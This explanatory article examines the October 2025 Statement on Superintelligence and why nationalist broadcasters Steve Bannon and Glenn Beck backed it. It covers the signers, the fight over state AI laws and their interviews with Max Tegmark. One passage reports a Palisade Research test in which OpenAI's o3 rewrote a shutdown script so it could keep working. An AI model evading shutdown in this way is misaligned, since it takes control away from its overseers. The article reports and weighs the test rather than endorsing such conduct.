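# Nationalist Commentators and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

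## What did the Statement on Superintelligence say, and who signed it?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence open letter, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on building AI that far exceeds human abilities, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports building it. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI, as well as a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, several religious leaders and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former White House aide to Donald Trump who hosts the political programme *War Room*, and Glenn Beck, a conservative talk-radio host, also signed. Both broadcast to Trump's supporters, and Trump's White House was then trying to reduce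 limits on AI development.

### The sentence and its terms

The Future of Life Institute's thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the project also has "strong public buy-in". The ban would have no expiry date, so anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would first have to persuade both scientists and the public.

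The signers did not specify how anyone would measure a consensus, how much public support counts as strong, or which government would enforce the rule. Critics on the right attacked this omission within days, but it looks deliberate. In a short preamble, FLI says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. The hope is that someone with private doubts will speak up after seeing that an admiral and a talk-radio host both signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, called the statement "basically common sense" and said it was not a detailed policy proposal. The blogger thezvi quotes that remark and agrees with it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

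People promoting the statement disagreed about whether to call it a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a signer, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "experts want to ban it". Both remarks come from FLI's press release, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), issued on the day of the launch, although the copy on FLI's website is dated March 2026. The statement's wording allows both readings, because it would forbid the work only until someone had made the case for safety and won the public over.

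FLI gave two definitions of superintelligence. The statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release describes AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The release's definition is easier to meet. A system that beat every living person at mathematics, programming and law but could not manage a long negotiation or run a company would count as superintelligence under the release and probably not under the preamble, so a government using the release's wording would have to act sooner. People signed under the preamble, so its stricter definition is the better guide to what they endorsed.

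Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is less advanced than superintelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Read literally, the statement does not cover AGI. However, people use the two terms interchangeably, as CBS News pointed out in its report on the launch, *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council, signed the statement but wrote a supporting comment that is entirely about AGI. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because a developer might reach superintelligence without planning to. thezvi reads the prohibition as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence, which could include some work on lesser systems.

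The word "controllably" in the statement refers to the danger that AI researchers call loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system that affects them. FLI's preamble lists control among many other worries, starting with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, moving to losses of "freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", and ending with national security and possible human extinction. A trade unionist, a pastor and a general could each find a reason to sign in that list. A signature doesn't show which reason the signer had in mind, which matters a great deal when interpreting Bannon's and Beck's support.

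The signers were clearer about which kinds of AI they would accept, and none of them was asking for chatbots to disappear. The preamble opens with praise for "AI tools", meaning AI that does useful work under human direction, and several signers contrasted such tools with superintelligence in their own comments. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted rapid development of tools that cure diseases but no "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and preferred controllable tools that help people today.

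### The Future of Life Institute and the letters of 2023

Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded FLI in 2014 with four others, including Anthony Aguirre, now its executive director, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor. FLI makes grants and campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* that Tallinn and Elon Musk were early supporters. In 2021, FLI had an endowment of about $666 million, most of it from a gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The AI news site Transformer disclosed in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that FLI is a donor to its publisher.

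FLI had also published an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, but no major company paused. According to CBS News, Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that was much less demanding. The *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no law or pause, which made it easy for people building the technology to sign. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the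 signers.

The 2025 statement calls for a ban, which the extinction sentence did not, but unlike the pause letter it does not ask for current work to stop. thezvi refused to sign the pause letter, considering it deeply flawed, but signed the other two. thezvi writes that opponents have used the pause letter for years to mock anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI, whether or not that person ever wanted a pause. FLI's 2025 wording gives such opponents less to mock because it praises AI tools and sets conditions for lifting the ban.

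### The signers

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The table lists some signers whom FLI publicised or whose support became known within days.

| Group | Signers | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize; Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook |
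| Other scholars | Frank Wilczek, John C. Mather, Daron Acemoğlu | Nobel laureates, two in physics and one in economics |
| Security officials | Mike Mullen, Susan Rice | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs under George W. Bush and Obama; Obama's national security adviser |
| Politicians | Mary Robinson, Joe Crowley, Don Beyer | Former president of Ireland; a former and a serving Democratic congressman |
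| Religious figures | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, Paolo Benanti | Two American evangelical leaders; the Pope's adviser on AI |
| Business people | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson | Co-founder of Apple; founder of the Virgin Group |
| Artists and royalty | Stephen Fry, will.i.am, Prince Harry and Meghan | An actor, a musician, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
| Conservative broadcasters | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck | Hosts with large audiences among Trump's supporters |

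FLI featured the two broadcasters prominently. The statement's front page opened with ten names, and Bannon and Beck were sixth and seventh, after the scientists and businessmen but before Rice and Mullen. In the headline of its press release, FLI called Hinton and Bengio "AI pioneers" and Bannon and Beck "leading media voices". CBS News described the two broadcasters' presence as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement.

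Aguirre explained the breadth of the list by questioning the legitimacy of the companies' race to replace people with smarter machines. He said in the press release that the race is out of step with what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what religious leaders feel is right. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he added, and FLI had now asked through the statement and an opinion poll published the same day. A list of computer scientists could have supported only his point about safety. Tegmark, who was more openly tactical, told CBS News that earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in. Because the president was a Republican, that plan needed signatories whom Republicans listen to.

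Moore's signature probably matters as much as the broadcasters' do. Transformer identifies him as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and takes his signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. That inference is fair for evangelical leaders but weaker for their congregations. It is hard to identify prominent conservative signatories beyond Moore, Kim, Bannon and Beck. FLI's October newsletter mentions seven former members of Congress from both parties without naming them, and neither the newsletter nor the press release names a conservative media figure other than Bannon and Beck. Joe Allen, who covers AI for Bannon's *War Room*, would be an obvious candidate, but whether he signed is unconfirmed.

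Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, were not among the signers FLI announced. Musk was not among them either. Tegmark said he sympathized with the executives, whom he sees as trapped in a race where each fears that a rival will overtake them. Some of their employees did sign. FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, counts researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the supporters, along with a few executives of smaller AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque. FLI announced no signers from the Trump administration.

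### How many people signed

The list opened with names FLI had gathered in advance. AFP, in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), counted more than 700 on 22 October, and other reports that day gave about 800. Members of the public then began to sign, and by the end of the day FLI was advertising more than 15,000 signatures. Within days Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000. thezvi recorded 32,214 by 27 October, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000. FLI's October newsletter has "almost 65,000" in its text and "over 65,000" in its headline.

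After that the figures conflict. The Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015 signatures in June 2026. A month later the statement's website showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI verifies signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review them, so the drop might be due to a clean-up, or to a counter that wasn't updated. The list also dates the statement to September 2025, a month too early, which is a reason to trust it less, so about 71,000 is the safer figure. In either case, nearly all the growth after the first day came from members of the public, and the total measures how well FLI and its allies mobilised people more than it measures expert opinion.

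### The populist right and the tech right

Bannon and Beck belong to the populist right, one side of a division within Trump's coalition. The populist right puts nation, workers and religion before business interests and distrusts elites, including those of Silicon Valley. Its nationalist commentators on AI are chiefly Bannon, Beck and Allen. On the other side, the tech right consists of investors, officials and analysts who want companies to develop AI quickly and with little regulation. In October 2025 the tech right had better access to power. Transformer reported that David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" only the week before the launch, and that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had recently dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. Semafor observed in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*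 (2025) that Trump was using AI to mock his opponents online while Bannon and others among his keenest supporters grew uneasy about it. Dastin thought that Bannon's signature reflected "potentially growing AI unease among the populist right", at a time when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the administration. The word "potentially" was sensible, because on launch day the evidence for a populist revolt against AI was a handful of well-known names, and neither Bannon nor Beck had answered Reuters' request for comment.

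## Why were Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck already opposed to superintelligence?

Both broadcasters had warned their audiences about AI well before FLI published its statement, Bannon since about 2021. Bannon came to the subject through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, for instance by merging with machines. He considers transhumanism blasphemous and sees the businessmen who fund it as enemies of the American worker. Beck's warnings in 2025 were closer to those of AI researchers, as he told listeners that machines would soon improve themselves and that nobody would be able to switch them off.

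### Bannon, Joe Allen and the singularity

Around 2021 Bannon came across an article in *The Federalist*, a conservative magazine, about people who hope to upload their minds to computers. He praised it on *War Room*, invited its writer, Joe Allen, onto the programme, and offered him a job the same day. Allen, who had studied religion and science at university, became the programme's transhumanism editor. He told this story to the podcast Hearts of Oak in April 2023. That August, War Room Books published Allen's *Dark Aeon*, with a foreword by Bannon. The book describes transhumanism as a merger of humankind with "the Machine" that began with smartphones and will progress to wiring brains.

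Allen and Bannon both often talk about the "singularity". The mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993, arguing that a machine more intelligent than people would set off a cascade of technological change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2045. Allen told Hearts of Oak that at Kurzweil's singularity technology would be out of human control and would make all the decisions. But he worried more about people's faith in the singularity, which he called a "techno-religion" that could do harm whether or not the event ever came. He also called killer AI a diversion from nearer dangers, such as surveillance and social control, that would require only much weaker systems. So in 2023 Allen, who covered AI for Bannon, was playing down a danger that the scientists behind the statement take very seriously.

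Bannon uses "singularity" to mean an event in the human body, with AI as one of several industries leading to it, whereas Kurzweil's singularity is above all an event in machine intelligence. In a speech during Joe Biden's presidency, transcribed by the liberal monitoring group Media Matters, Bannon said that technologists wanted to be immortal and were paying for a "human 2.0". He borrowed the language of the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory about elites replacing white populations with immigrants, and said that the people really being replaced were *Homo sapiens*. He gave a fuller version early in 2025 in *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, published by The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. He said that five or six industries, including AGI, robotics, gene editing and quantum computing, were converging on a point at which some people would become "enhanced". He guessed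 that at least a third of the population would accept chips and designer babies, and said that the children of religious families who refused would then lose out.

Bannon also warned that AI would destroy jobs. On 28 May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Bannon took up the warning on *War Room* the same day and predicted mass unemployment, "particularly among entry-level people under 30", as quoted in Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). Amodei's interview lent authority to a view Bannon already held. Months earlier he had told the Harvard students that the jobs people usually hold in their twenties would soon be gone. He was fairly measured on *War Room* that day, allowing that AI might have "tremendous upside" and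 asking for someone to review it before it got out of hand.

Within three weeks Bannon was calling the heads of the AI companies the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", though he named only Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025), he said they were after eternal life, money and power, and concluded, "It must be stopped." On 3 October, nineteen days before the statement, he gave an interview that Becker published as *Steve Bannon*. In it he said that AI was "literally out of control" and that three or four companies were heading for AGI with no controls at all.

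### Beck's broadcasts in 2025

In his segments on AI, Beck takes something that a technology executive or researcher has said, explains the terms, and tells the audience to take it literally. Early in 2025 he did this with Musk's remark that humanity stood on the "event horizon of the singularity". In *Elon Musk's AI 'singularity' WARNING explained*, from The Blaze, the media company he founded, Beck compared this to a ship at the edge of a black hole, past the point where it could turn around. In the same segment he attacked Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, for suggesting that governments pool their citizens' health records and genetic data for AI to analyse.

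On 24 April, six months before the statement, Beck interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who would also sign it. Kokotajlo defined superintelligence as fully autonomous AI that is better than humans at everything, and said that the companies' chief executives openly intend to build it. He had left OpenAI, giving up equity worth millions, because he saw little effort going into how to control systems smarter than people. The Blaze's *'Permanent dystopia'* (2025) took its headline from his description of what might follow if things went wrong.

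The segment closest to the researchers' concerns came soon after, around the end of May. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had given several models a series of mathematics problems and inserted a shutdown instruction after the third. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the shutdown script so it could continue. Beck read out a newspaper report of the test in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators* and based an argument on it. He agreed with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that people should unplug AI systems that start to communicate in a language nobody understands, but asked what would happen if the data centre were the size of a city, or were running the stock market or the nation's defences. He expected machines to begin improving themselves within a year, after which people would no longer understand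 what they were unplugging.

That is a recognisable version of the argument about loss of control, but Beck went well beyond the test. The test showed that a model could get around one instruction in a contrived setting, by tampering with a script during a mathematics exercise. That is far from showing that a model could run a country's defences against its government's wishes.

He was even less careful in July, after Musk's xAI released Grok 4. Beck described three stages, from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, and said that the step from the second to the third "could be overnight". He claimed that Grok 4 scored 100% on any test in any field. He also reported that it scored 16.2% on ARC-AGI, a test meant to measure how close a system is to AGI, so the two figures can't both be right. The Blaze covered the segment on 12 July in *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins*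 (2025). The record of a House hearing held four days later includes the article, though that doesn't show whether members agreed with it.

### The fight over state AI laws

By then the populist right had won a victory over the AI industry. In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package, with a clause that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law in this way is called federal pre-emption. The idea for this version came from the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, and supporters argued that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules while Congress worked out one. Ted Cruz of Texas took it up in the Senate. To satisfy the rules for budget bills, he tied it to broadband money, so states that regulated AI would risk losing federal grants. The new money was $500 million, but the Center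 for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the wording probably put a whole $42.5 billion programme at risk.

Opposition to the clause was broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against it. Two groups well to the right, the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, also opposed it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Teamsters union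 and the Institute for Family Studies. It also quotes Amodei, one of Bannon's horsemen, who thought ten years was far too long when AI might transform the world in two.

Bannon joined the final day's campaign against the clause only after the conservative lawyer Mike Davis persuaded him. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz had agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had until then been the clause's loudest critic in the party. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some child-safety laws. Most people thought that settled the matter. At eight on Monday morning, Davis telephoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room* to attack the deal. Tina Nguyen writes in The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Bannon hesitated because he had plenty of other things in the bill to push his audience on. Once he agreed, they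 spent the day denouncing an "AI amnesty", and Davis says that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also telephoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. Davis lobbied the White House and said that he texted Trump directly to advise staying neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*. That evening Blackburn abandoned the compromise and filed an amendment to remove the clause. Trump stayed silent. At about half past four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1.

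Bannon's role in this is disputed. Blackburn's office denied that he had persuaded her. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives much of the credit to LawAI, a legal research group whose analysis on the Sunday night suggested that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups took that analysis to Senate leaders the next day. The lopsided vote is also a poor measure of senators' opinions. According to Nguyen, the Senate was split about evenly until Susan Collins of Maine joined the amendment, after which Republicans had little reason to keep supporting a clause that was going to lose, so even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn most likely had several good reasons to change her mind, and Bannon's audience probably made it safer for her to do so.

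The battle mattered for the statement because FLI was watching. Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, told Nguyen that events had gone "basically" as Davis and Bannon described them. So FLI already regarded Bannon in July as someone who could move Republican senators, and less than four months later it put his name near the top of its list. Beck doesn't appear in Nguyen's account, and superintelligence is mostly absent too. Davis complained about copyright, harm to children and companies that silence conservatives, and Blackburn's complaints were much the same. The fight gave Bannon allies against the AI companies, several of whom had never considered the risk of losing control of AI.

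### Four motives

Bannon's religious objection is the oldest and best-documented part of his record. It runs from the "human 2.0" speech through *Dark Aeon* to the October interview, where he called the pursuit of eternal life an "exact mockery of God". Allen, who knows Bannon well, told Salon that the four horsemen were not meant literally, but that when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, he meant it more literally than Allen himself would. In autumn 2025, in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Allen, who describes himself as a "heterodox Christian", called the making of a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Allen objects to the superhuman machine itself, which fits FLI's statement exactly. Bannon's objection fits it less well, because most of what he describes with horror, such as brain chips and gene-edited children,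 would remain legal under a ban on superintelligence.

Beck objected to AI on religious grounds. He told listeners that people had denied their creator and might now expect their own creation to deny them. He called AI the "tower of Babel in reverse", because the machines being built would be the ones to scatter into languages nobody understands. A machine could imitate a person's words and art, he said, but it could not love, repent or kneel "at the foot of a cross". In this view, AI's worth is limited however capable it becomes. Beck also has a reason to care about control that a secular researcher wouldn't have, because people who surrender to a thing without a soul give up something that intelligence can't replace.

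The evidence that Beck feared losing control of AI in the sense researchers mean is much stronger than the evidence that Bannon did. Most of what Beck said about AI that spring and summer was about self-improvement, shutdown and the difficulty of pulling the plug. When Bannon told Becker that AI was "literally out of control", his next sentence was about three or four companies with no guardrails. He was describing an uncontrolled industry, which a regulator could in principle bring under control.

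Bannon has acted most on his hostility to concentrated corporate power. He calls his movement "neo-Brandeisian", after Louis Brandeis, the judge who held that very large companies threaten democracy, and he wants the government to break up the technology giants. After the Senate vote he told Nguyen that he was "not against AI", only against unregulated AI "driven by four people". He always names individuals, though not always the same ones. This time they were Altman, Musk, Amodei and David Sacks, the White House adviser, and he later added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His remedy also fits poorly with the statement's, because breaking up the largest companies could leave more firms racing towards superintelligence. That would make things worse if the danger is superintelligence itself rather than monopoly.

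Beck also distrusts the companies, though their size bothers him less than what they could know and fake. He objected to Ellison's database and to letting OpenAI decide what is real now that anyone can generate convincing video. The alternative, proving that each person online is human, worried him too. He said "we may have to build 1984" to stop *1984*, because such proof might require the kind of surveillance he fears.

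The concern for workers is almost entirely Bannon's, and none of the Beck segments described above focuses on jobs. Bannon raised the subject with the Harvard students, on *War Room*, with Becker and with Axios. *Tech Billionaire Dario Amodei Warns About Looming Jobs Apocalypse*, in The Daily Beast, quotes his prediction to Axios that entry-level jobs would be "eviscerated". He ties the issue to his older campaign against H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. He complains that technology companies would rather hire foreigners or use AI than employ young Americans. But this is a weak reason for banning superintelligence in particular, since much less capable AI could do the damage he describes.

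Both men relied on people they distrust for much of their evidence, which weakens their case. Bannon got his job figures from Amodei and his sense of an approaching "Big Bang" from the horsemen, while Beck drew on Schmidt, Musk and Ellison. Daron Acemoğlu, an economist who also later signed the statement, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings amount to marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. Bannon partly agreed. In the October interview he called the rise in AI-related shares "AI fantasy" and a bubble as bad as that of the 1990s, then moments later said the same industry was on course for AGI. A company can be both overpriced and dangerous, but he did not try to reconcile the two claims.

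### A feud, or an audience?

Salon also suggested that AI "may just be another front" in Bannon's struggle with Musk for influence over Trump. The two had fallen out. According to OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025), Musk said in December 2024 that he would "go to war" for H-1B visas, and Bannon called him "evil". In January 2025 Bannon accused Musk of wanting "techno-feudalism on a global scale", in an interview excerpted in Livingston's *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*. He later urged Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company.

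Bannon's feud with Musk is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Bannon had hired Allen more than three years before the visa quarrel and published Allen's book more than a year before it. His list of villains also includes Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who were not competing with him for influence over Trump. Some of the hostility to Musk was also about technology. Allen had called Musk a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hidden inside, according to Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!*, and Bannon told the Harvard students that Musk was furthest ahead in "putting chips in people's brains". The feud probably made Bannon more vocal in 2025 and influenced whom he targeted. It does not explain the opposition of Beck, who quoted Musk as evidence of the danger.

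The other suspicion, that they were giving listeners what they wanted, is harder to dismiss. Bannon told The Harvard Salient that audiences want urgent news they can't get elsewhere, and recalled that *War Room* lost about a third of its audience for a month after the 2020 election. Warnings of a catastrophe that the mainstream press underrates suit such a programme well. Still, he took on a transhumanism editor more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when there can't have been much demand for one. In June 2025 he fought a clause in the president's own bill, and according to Nguyen, Trump had reportedly approved the compromise.

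Bannon's response to Amodei's warning about office jobs is also telling, because his listeners would surely have preferred Charlie Kirk's answer. Kirk, the founder of Turning Point USA, told conservatives that AI would mostly hurt college-educated Democrats and would probably spare people who work with their hands. Bannon presented the loss of office jobs as a disaster for the young.

The evidence that Beck was sincere is thinner than it is for Bannon. The broadcasts from before the statement all date from 2025, when AI was already a popular subject, and the only evidence that his concern is older is his own claim, made in February 2026, that he had been studying AI and warning about it since the 1990s. He also has a habit of announcing deadlines, such as "the last year that we have before things get really weird", which make good radio whether or not he believes them. Still, it's reasonable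 to take him as sincere, because he kept returning to the technical question of control when he could have told an easier story about liberal Silicon Valley.

### Beck's own AI

Unlike Bannon, who calls himself a Luddite, Beck was building an AI system while he gave these warnings. In the segment on the shutdown test, he said that two teams, one in each hemisphere, were working in shifts around the clock on a project of his. By February 2026 he had "Glenn AI", which draws on a private library of everything he has said over thirty years. In The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), he said it had produced a monologue about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) while he, unaware of this, was writing his own on the same subject. He offered listeners a comparison of the two.

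He had given his reasons the previous spring. He said AI is "a tool" and people would be all right if it was in good hands, open about its programming and careful about its sources. He didn't trust anyone at OpenAI's level to provide that, so making his own was the natural next step. Making his own AI is consistent with a statement that praises AI tools and opposes only superintelligence, but it gives him a commercial interest in the view that the remedy for untrustworthy AI is AI from someone the audience already trusts.

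His emphasis had also shifted by then. He still found Palisade's test disturbing, but he told listeners not to mistake fluent language for a mind, and said the greatest danger for now was that people would hand over their judgement because it was convenient. He used himself as an example, saying that fifteen years earlier he had warned people never to let a company scan their faces, but he later let Apple scan his because he was tired of typing passwords.

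## What did Bannon and Beck tell their audiences about the statement?

Bannon and Beck both had Max Tegmark, FLI's president, on their programmes on 22 October 2025 and asked their listeners to sign the statement. Their audiences mainly heard that a few men in San Francisco were deciding the future of the human race without their consent. Tegmark adapted his argument to the audience. On Beck's programme he talked about merging with machines, his two-year-old son and corporate welfare, and said very little about why superintelligence would be hard to control. He also got the history of thalidomide badly wrong, and Beck's company repeated the error.

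### Revolt of the Luddites

Bannon's programme that day, episode 4870 of *War Room*, was titled "Revolt of the Luddites". It opened with clips of technology executives, and then Bannon introduced the subject. Tegmark made the case for the statement, Joe Allen put it in religious terms, and the audience was asked to sign.

Starting with the executives was shrewd, because the people building the technology had already described it in alarming terms. *War Room* listeners didn't have to take the word of an MIT professor, whom they have little reason to trust. Bannon had similarly used Dario Amodei's forecast of lost office jobs as evidence in May.

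Tegmark spoke of a "digital god", which came close to Allen's religious objection. A physicist can use that phrase as a figure of speech for something far more powerful than people, but Allen would take it much more seriously because he regards making a greater-than-human mind as blasphemy. The episode's automatic transcript attributes each guest's words to the other, so anyone quoting from it should be careful.

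The title also shows that the two programmes approached their listeners differently. Bannon invited his audience to join a revolt under the Luddites' name. On Beck's programme, Tegmark said that many people with a "horrible feeling" about AI kept quiet for fear of sounding like Luddites or fearmongers, and he assured them that they were neither crazy nor alone.

### Beck's interview with Tegmark

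Beck told Tegmark he was a longtime fan, then read the statement aloud and asked him to confirm that there was nothing more to it. The rush transcript, published as *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, is full of mishearings, but the conversation is clear enough to follow.

Beck then named seven signatories: Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Bannon, himself, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Yuval Noah Harari, whose presence he called "mind-boggling". He left out the scientists, so Tegmark added Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, comparing them to Einstein and Oppenheimer. When Beck asked what all these people had in common, Tegmark said the question was whether machines would work for people or the future would be all about the machines. He later compared the situation to an invasion from space, which would put everyone on the same side.

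Beck then repeatedly asked how to stop it. He challenged Tegmark, pointing out that the United States and China were both rushing ahead, that Sam Altman and others would have laboratories and computing power regardless of any petition, and that somebody in China had already broken the taboo Tegmark cited as a model.

Tegmark first answered that people should distrust anyone who calls the technology unstoppable. He compared AI companies' lobbyists to an invading army telling the other side that resistance is pointless. The companies do gain if everyone gives up, so he has a good point about their motives, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Tegmark then offered precedents.

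Tegmark's first precedent was human cloning. He said he could make a lot of money by cloning talented people and altering their DNA, but that society had discussed the idea in the 1970s, decided it might lose control of the species, and stigmatised it so heavily that it never happened. Beck asked whether someone in China had in fact done it. Tegmark said yes, and that the Chinese government had sent the man to prison.

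They were almost certainly talking about He Jiankui, who edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls but did not clone anyone. He announced the twins' birth in 2018 and received a three-year sentence the following year. The dates are also slightly off. Scientists did argue about genetic engineering in the 1970s, but most countries' laws against human cloning followed the 1997 announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The precedent still mostly holds. Congress has never banned human cloning, so in America stigma has done much to prevent it, as Tegmark said. The comparison is weaker on money, because nobody had built an industry around human cloning when the taboo took hold, whereas by October 2025 several of the world's richest companies were competing to build the most capable AI.

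Beck, still worried about Altman, asked whether anyone could stop the people with the laboratories in time. Tegmark cited drug approval as a second precedent. He said companies could sell any medicine they liked until a disaster created the political will for safety standards, and nobody he knew in biotechnology wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He added that a restaurant across the street from an AI company had to satisfy a health inspector before selling its first sandwich, so exempting only AI companies from safety standards was "corporate welfare".

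The comparison with medicines fits the statement better than the cloning story does, since drug developers also have to show that their products are safe. But the FDA mainly controls which drugs companies may sell or test on people, and chemists can make new molecules in the laboratory without its permission. The statement would forbid development itself, because a superintelligence might be dangerous before anyone sold it. The FDA also doesn't need "strong public buy-in" to approve a drug, and Tegmark did not explain who would decide whether AI had it.

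Beck made his own appeal just before an advertising break. He said he had signed the statement alongside friends and people he disagreed with on almost everything, and explained why such different people had signed: "This is the end of humanity, if we lose control of our technology." He said technology would then become "a master and not a tool". He told listeners where to find the statement and promised to ask Tegmark what their signatures would be used for.

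First, though, Beck read an advertisement for Patriot Mobile, a telephone company that describes itself as Christian and conservative and gives part of its customers' bills to causes they are likely to support. He said every monthly bill was a statement about what you value, and switching was a way to "take a stand". He had just asked his listeners to think about signing in nearly the same way. They are used to hearing that small personal choices are acts of political resistance, and signing a one-sentence petition fits easily with that idea.

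When asked, Tegmark said the goal was to make public how many people were worried, so that others would feel free to speak up. This is FLI's idea of common knowledge. He also mentioned its new poll, in which about one in twenty Americans favoured the present race. Listeners who had heard Beck ask how to stop superintelligence were given reasons to think it possible and a website to visit, but Tegmark did not name a bill, agency or politician for them to support.

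Toward the end, Beck said that AI would change or eliminate millions of jobs, but that people who remembered it was a tool had nothing to fear. He warned that too many would let their brains "go soft" and allow AI to make their decisions, and that if it then became general intelligence or superintelligence, "you're a slave to it". This warning included AGI, which the statement doesn't prohibit, and treated ordinary over-reliance on chatbots as a step toward that outcome. Beck then read the statement a second time and told his audience, "That's all you're signing." This was accurate and probably helped, since people could sign without sharing his worry about soft brains or any of Harari's other views.

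### What Altman wrote in "The Merge"

Both programmes used a passage from an essay Altman wrote in 2017, two years after he helped found OpenAI. On Beck's programme, Tegmark introduced it as something Altman wrote before "his media team" told him to tone it down.

Altman wrote in *The Merge* that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." He guessed that humans could either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then dwindle to a side branch of evolution, or find a way to make a merge succeed. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

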